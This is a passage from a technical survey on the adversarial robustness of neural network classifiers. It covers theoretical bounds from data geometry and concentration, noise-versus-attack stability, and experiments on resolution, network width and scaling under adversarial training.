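At $\rho = 0.9$, this is ten times $2/\delta$, the minimum for any function that fits the two labels. Keeping the output constant over a larger radius makes the function steeper.

If only the sign of the output has to be right, a function can be robust and smooth at once. For labels of $\pm1$, Yu and colleagues construct a network that computes

$$f(x) = y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(1 - \frac{2}{\delta}\,\|x-x_i\|_\infty\right),$$

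where $x_i$ is the training input nearest to $x$. It has the right sign at every distance below $\delta/2$ and the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, $2/\delta$, when $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures distances. The construction uses on the order of $nd\log d$ nonzero weights, close to the $nd$ parameters at which the law permits a constant $L$ for Euclidean distances.

Unlike the law, the lower bounds for robust memorisation also need neither random inputs nor noisy labels. They come from specially constructed data sets, and other data sets may be much easier to memorise robustly. For example, two neurons are enough for every ratio below 1 if the two classes differ along a single direction by a fixed amount equal to the separation.

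The upper bounds show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may still converge to a fragile fit, as it does for some clustered data. Egosi and colleagues leave open whether trained networks of logarithmic width can memorise robustly. Yu and colleagues prove that even for networks with two hidden neurons, deciding whether any choice of weights robustly memorises a given data set is NP-hard. Their large networks avoid this difficulty because an explicit formula gives the weights.

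These guarantees apply only near training inputs. Yu and colleagues cite a result by Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) that robustly separating two infinite sets of inputs, rather than finitely many training examples, can require exponentially many parameters.

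## Bounds from data geometry, and measurements on trained networks

The theorems on robust memorisation are stated in terms of the number of neurons or parameters. Other theorems use no properties of the network and treat a classifier only as a division of the input space into regions, one for each class. In a high-dimensional space, most points in a region can lie close to its edge, whatever the region's shape.

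### Classes that fill part of a cube

Images with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 are points in a unit cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. If the images of this class fill a share of the cube larger than

$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2},$$

then the classifier gets at least one of them wrong, or a perturbation of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$ changes its label.

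For $\varepsilon = 1$, the threshold is about 2.2%. At $d = 3{,}072$, two random points in the cube are typically 22.6 apart, so a perturbation of length 1 is 4.4% of that distance. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by 0.018, or less than five of the 255 brightness steps. The threshold does not depend on $d$, but distances in the cube grow like $\sqrt d$, so the relative size of the perturbation shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, as it does in random networks.

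The proof turns Gaussian vectors into points of the cube by applying the Gaussian distribution function $\Phi$ to each coordinate. The slope of $\Phi$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this map shrinks all distances by a factor of at least 2.5. For Gaussian vectors, the isoperimetric inequality says that a half-space has the smallest neighbourhood of all sets with the same probability. It follows that if a set fills a share $\Phi(\alpha)$ of the cube, the points within $\varepsilon$ of it fill at least

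$$\Phi(\alpha + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon).$$

Once this exceeds one half, some of these points must have a different label. For $\varepsilon = 1$, a share of 0.6% is enough. The exponential formula is a simpler but weaker version.

A second theorem covers most images of a class instead of just one. Let $U$ be the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution on the cube. For a random image of the class, the classifier is wrong or a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ changes the label with probability at least

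$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is 99.3%. With $\varepsilon = 2$, it remains informative until $U$ reaches about 3.6 million.

Other limits on the attacker give different results. If the attacker may change a few pixel values by any amount, changing 107 of the 3,072 is enough for 95% of the images when $U = 1$. If every value may change by at most 8/255, there is no useful guarantee. For example, if a classifier split the cube by whether a single pixel value is above or below $1/2$, only about 6% of uniformly distributed images would be close enough to the boundary to flip.

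### The role of concentration

$U$ measures how concentrated a class is. If every pixel value in a class stays within one half of its range, the class fills at most $2^{-3072}$ of the cube and $U$ is at least about $10^{925}$. The bound then gives no guarantee for perturbations shorter than 26, a length greater than the distance between two random images. Real photographs are far more concentrated than this, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

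This kind of bound cannot show an effect of width or weight norm, because the proof uses only the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to the class. A network with ten neurons, a network with ten million and a lookup table all have the same bound if they assign the same share. The bound limits how robust any classifier can be, but it does not show how close a particular network comes to that limit.

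Shafahi and colleagues also argue that dimension alone does not lower the limit. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels, which multiplies the Euclidean length of the image by $b$. The perturbation needed to fool the best classifier also grows by a factor of exactly $b$, because a classifier for either size can be used on the other by enlarging the small images or averaging each block of the large ones. The perturbation therefore stays the same relative to the length of the image, as Tanay and Griffin found for a linear classifier.

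Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became more fragile as the digit images got larger. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling, withstanding twice the perturbation when the image's side length doubled. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks must therefore have come from their training. In another comparison, digits at 56 by 56 pixels ($d = 3{,}136$) were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs ($d = 3{,}072$), with or without adversarial training.

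### Data that allow a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, derive a condition that data must satisfy for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose the inputs lie in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, and a classifier is correct on a share $1-\delta$ of them under every perturbation up to length $\varepsilon$. Then at least one class must have a share $1-\delta$ of its probability in a set of volume at most $C e^{-d\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to this class.

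An input is safe only if it lies more than $\varepsilon$ inside its region. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ leaves at most $(1-\varepsilon)^d$ of the region's volume, which is about $10^{-141}$ for $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The condition is weaker than it looks, since shrinking a ball's radius by 10% leaves the same fraction of its volume. A class can therefore satisfy it without its images being at all alike.

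Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration, which requires each class to have most of its probability in a set of its own and very little within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Whenever this condition holds, a robust classifier exists.

Their main example is on the unit sphere. The inputs of one class are at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a fixed point. The other class is uniform on the rest of the sphere. A plane separates the two classes, and in high dimensions nearly all of the second class is far from the plane. A perturbation of length 0.01 can flip about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second, however large $d$ is. The sphere version of the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because the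 density of the first class is unbounded at the fixed point.

The two papers are consistent because one assumes spread-out classes and the other assumes concentrated ones. Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Data in a low-dimensional subspace can be strongly concentrated, but Melamed and colleagues showed that networks trained on such data with ordinary gradient descent remain sensitive to perturbations orthogonal to the subspace.

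### Stable under noise, fragile under attack

A classifier can withstand large random perturbations and still have a boundary very close to its inputs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, begin with a flat boundary at distance $\varepsilon$ from an input. A random perturbation from a ball of radius $R$ crosses it with probability at most

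$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

At $d = 3{,}072$, even perturbations from a ball of radius $10\varepsilon$ cross the boundary at most about once in ten million tries.

They extend this to two classes spread over overlapping balls of radius 1, with centres $2\varepsilon$ apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so typical inputs are about $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. The classifier is almost always right, but an adversarial step slightly longer than $\varepsilon$ usually changes its output, while much longer random steps almost never do. In another example, two half-balls touch along their flat sides, and typical inputs are so close to the boundary that random noise changes the output for a constant share of them in any dimension. Random tests miss the weakness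 in the first example because typical inputs there are farther from the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a median test accuracy of 95.8%. A gradient-based attack fooled the networks on 90% of test images. For each of these images, the researchers also tried 2,000 random perturbations. When the perturbations were up to five times as long as the successful attack, 2.6% of the images changed class at least once. At up to ten times the length, 41% did. For a pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has about 50 times as many input coordinates, only 2.5% of the images changed class at up to ten times the length.

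The contrast between noise and attack is clear, but the flat model does not fit these numbers. It predicts that random noise ten times as long as the attack would flip at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images in 2,000 tries per image. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attacks were longer than necessary. If the shortest perturbation were half as long as the attack's, the flat model would predict five or six flips in 2,000 tries per image.

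Training with random noise considerably reduced the networks' accuracy without making them much less susceptible. Sutton and colleagues also argue that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples. This is true of methods that search for adversarial examples by sampling, but it does not apply directly to randomised smoothing, which replaces the network with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and guarantees the robustness of that vote.

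### The same photographs at four resolutions

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested the effect of input dimension on a large set of trained networks. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so $d$ ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. The first data set shows vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and the second shows 30 kinds of food. The third contains AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

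They first measured how concentrated the classes are, by fitting a box around each class along its principal directions. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume for the seed classes was $e^{-0.80d}$, and at 96 by 96 it was $e^{-2.91d}$. With classes this concentrated, the cube theorem is empty for any realistic attack. Even at the lower resolution, it would take a typical change of half the brightness range in every pixel value. (They also corrected the exponent in that theorem, which the 2018 paper prints as $2\pi$.)

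The box volumes are rough estimates. The researchers used flips, crops and similar changes to produce at least 30,000 images per class. That is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions at 96 by 96 pixels, so the boxes are probably too thin in many directions. The measurement also does not show that the classes are well separated, which strong concentration requires.

The main experiment used three convolutional architectures (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a classifier built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions. Each had four versions, which used ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or denoising of the input. There were 192 networks across all data sets and resolutions. The attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed. The researchers recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool the network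 on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

The table shows results for the most robust network at each resolution, converted to root mean square changes on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. The last two columns give the ratio between targeted and untargeted attacks, averaged over target classes. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label.

| Data set | Change at 64 pixels | Change at 400 pixels | Reduction | Targeted / untargeted at 64 | Targeted / untargeted at 400 |
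|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 3.9 times | 1.95 | 1.50 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.4 times | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| Image generators | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 4.7 times | 1.86 | 1.97 |

All three data sets became easier to attack at higher resolution, but the measured reductions were smaller than the factor of 6.25 that the $1/\sqrt d$ rule predicts. The Euclidean length of the perturbation grew, for example from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food. These networks lie between random networks, for which the length stays constant, and the best classifier for enlarged digits, for which it grows as fast as the image.

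A higher resolution also adds detail to a photograph, which might itself make classification more fragile. The number of network inputs is not the only cause, because CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, yet the typical change needed to fool its ordinary version on the food images still fell by a factor of about 2.6 as resolution rose. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged small images, which added pixels but no detail, and vulnerability still grew.

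Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to targeted attacks. If every class fills at least a fraction $V_0$ of the cube, having to reach a particular class adds at most about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ to the guaranteed distance. For ten equal classes, this is 0.86 in any dimension, which becomes negligible relative to the size of the cube as the dimension grows. But the theorem again requires spread-out classes, and the researchers' measurements rule these out.

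In the experiments, targeted attacks needed perturbations 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones on average, and 1.7 to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target classes. The average ratio fell as resolution increased for seeds and food, but not for the image generators. The researchers tuned the step size only for the untargeted attack, which may have exaggerated the gap.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in adversarial vulnerability. They leave open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or network architecture, and their experiments do not separate these causes.

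### Width under adversarial training

Early work on adversarial training reported that wider networks were more robust. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* by separating the two conditions an image must meet to count as robust: the network classifies it correctly, and no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability, whether or not the predicted label is correct.

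They trained 34-layer WideResNets (residual networks with extra channels) on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly TRADES penalises changes in the output under attack. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The width factor in the table multiplies the number of channels in most layers.

| Width factor | Accuracy without attack, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best robust accuracy (λ) |
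|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 48.0% (9) |
| 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% (12) |
| 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% (18) |

With $\lambda$ fixed at 6, the wider networks were more accurate but slightly less stable, and increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy. With a separate $\lambda$ for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Researchers who tuned $\lambda$ on small networks and reused it on large ones therefore underestimated the benefit of width.

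Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with an upper bound on the input gradient that grows with width. Zhu and colleagues later traced this growth, for lazy networks, to the method of proof. Wu and colleagues' more direct evidence is that the largest loss gradients they measured along the attacker's path were generally higher in wider networks.

### Larger models and more data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of scale over a much larger range. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, with the same limit of 8/255. They then fitted the loss under attack as

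$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $E$ is the loss that remains at unlimited scale. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With good images, the best use of additional computing power was to increase model size and data at roughly similar rates.

Their best network, trained on 300 million images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, compared with the previous record of 71%. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and the researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Their best network used somewhat more than $10^{21}$. In a small test, people also reached only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. This part of the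 limit comes from how the attack is defined, so no network could remove it.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of its attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers random perturbations, masks, inserted objects and image corruptions. Sutton and colleagues show why resistance to such changes reveals little about the shortest adversarial perturbation.

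*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computing power adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate on text classifiers down to 10% without losing more than 2 points of accuracy. The classifiers are built on language models of different sizes. None of them reached this target when trained with a weaker attack based on random tokens. The theorems on Euclidean perturbations do not cover changes to text, so these results cannot test them.

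### Which predictions the data can test

In the resolution experiments on those three data sets, relative perturbations in trained networks shrank more slowly than $1/\sqrt d$. This does not contradict the theorems, which prove the $1/\sqrt d$ rate only for random and lazy networks, but the rate should not be assumed to hold for ordinary trained networks.

The width experiments by Wu and colleagues test the claim that greater width makes adversarially trained networks less robust. With a suitable $\lambda$, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 8 points as the width factor increased from 1 to 10. The experiments cannot test the width thresholds for robust memorisation, because even the narrowest network is far wider than any threshold below $d$. It has 16 channels at each of 1,024 positions after its first layer, or 16,384 neurons for 3,072 inputs.

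The law of robustness is harder to test with such data, because it applies only to models that fit noisy labels. Bartoldson and colleagues used nearly every training image only once when fitting their curves, so those networks had little chance to memorise noise. With 100 million images, the law's threshold $nd$ would be about 300 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times the size of their largest network. The gains from larger models are compatible with the law but do not confirm its rate. Their networks also differ in depth, so the results do not isolate the effect of width.

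None of these studies varies the weight norm while keeping everything else fixed. A direct test of the law would require training networks of several widths until they all fit the same noisy labels, then measuring their steepest gradients. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, and later Shmalo, ran this kind of test, but only with random inputs.
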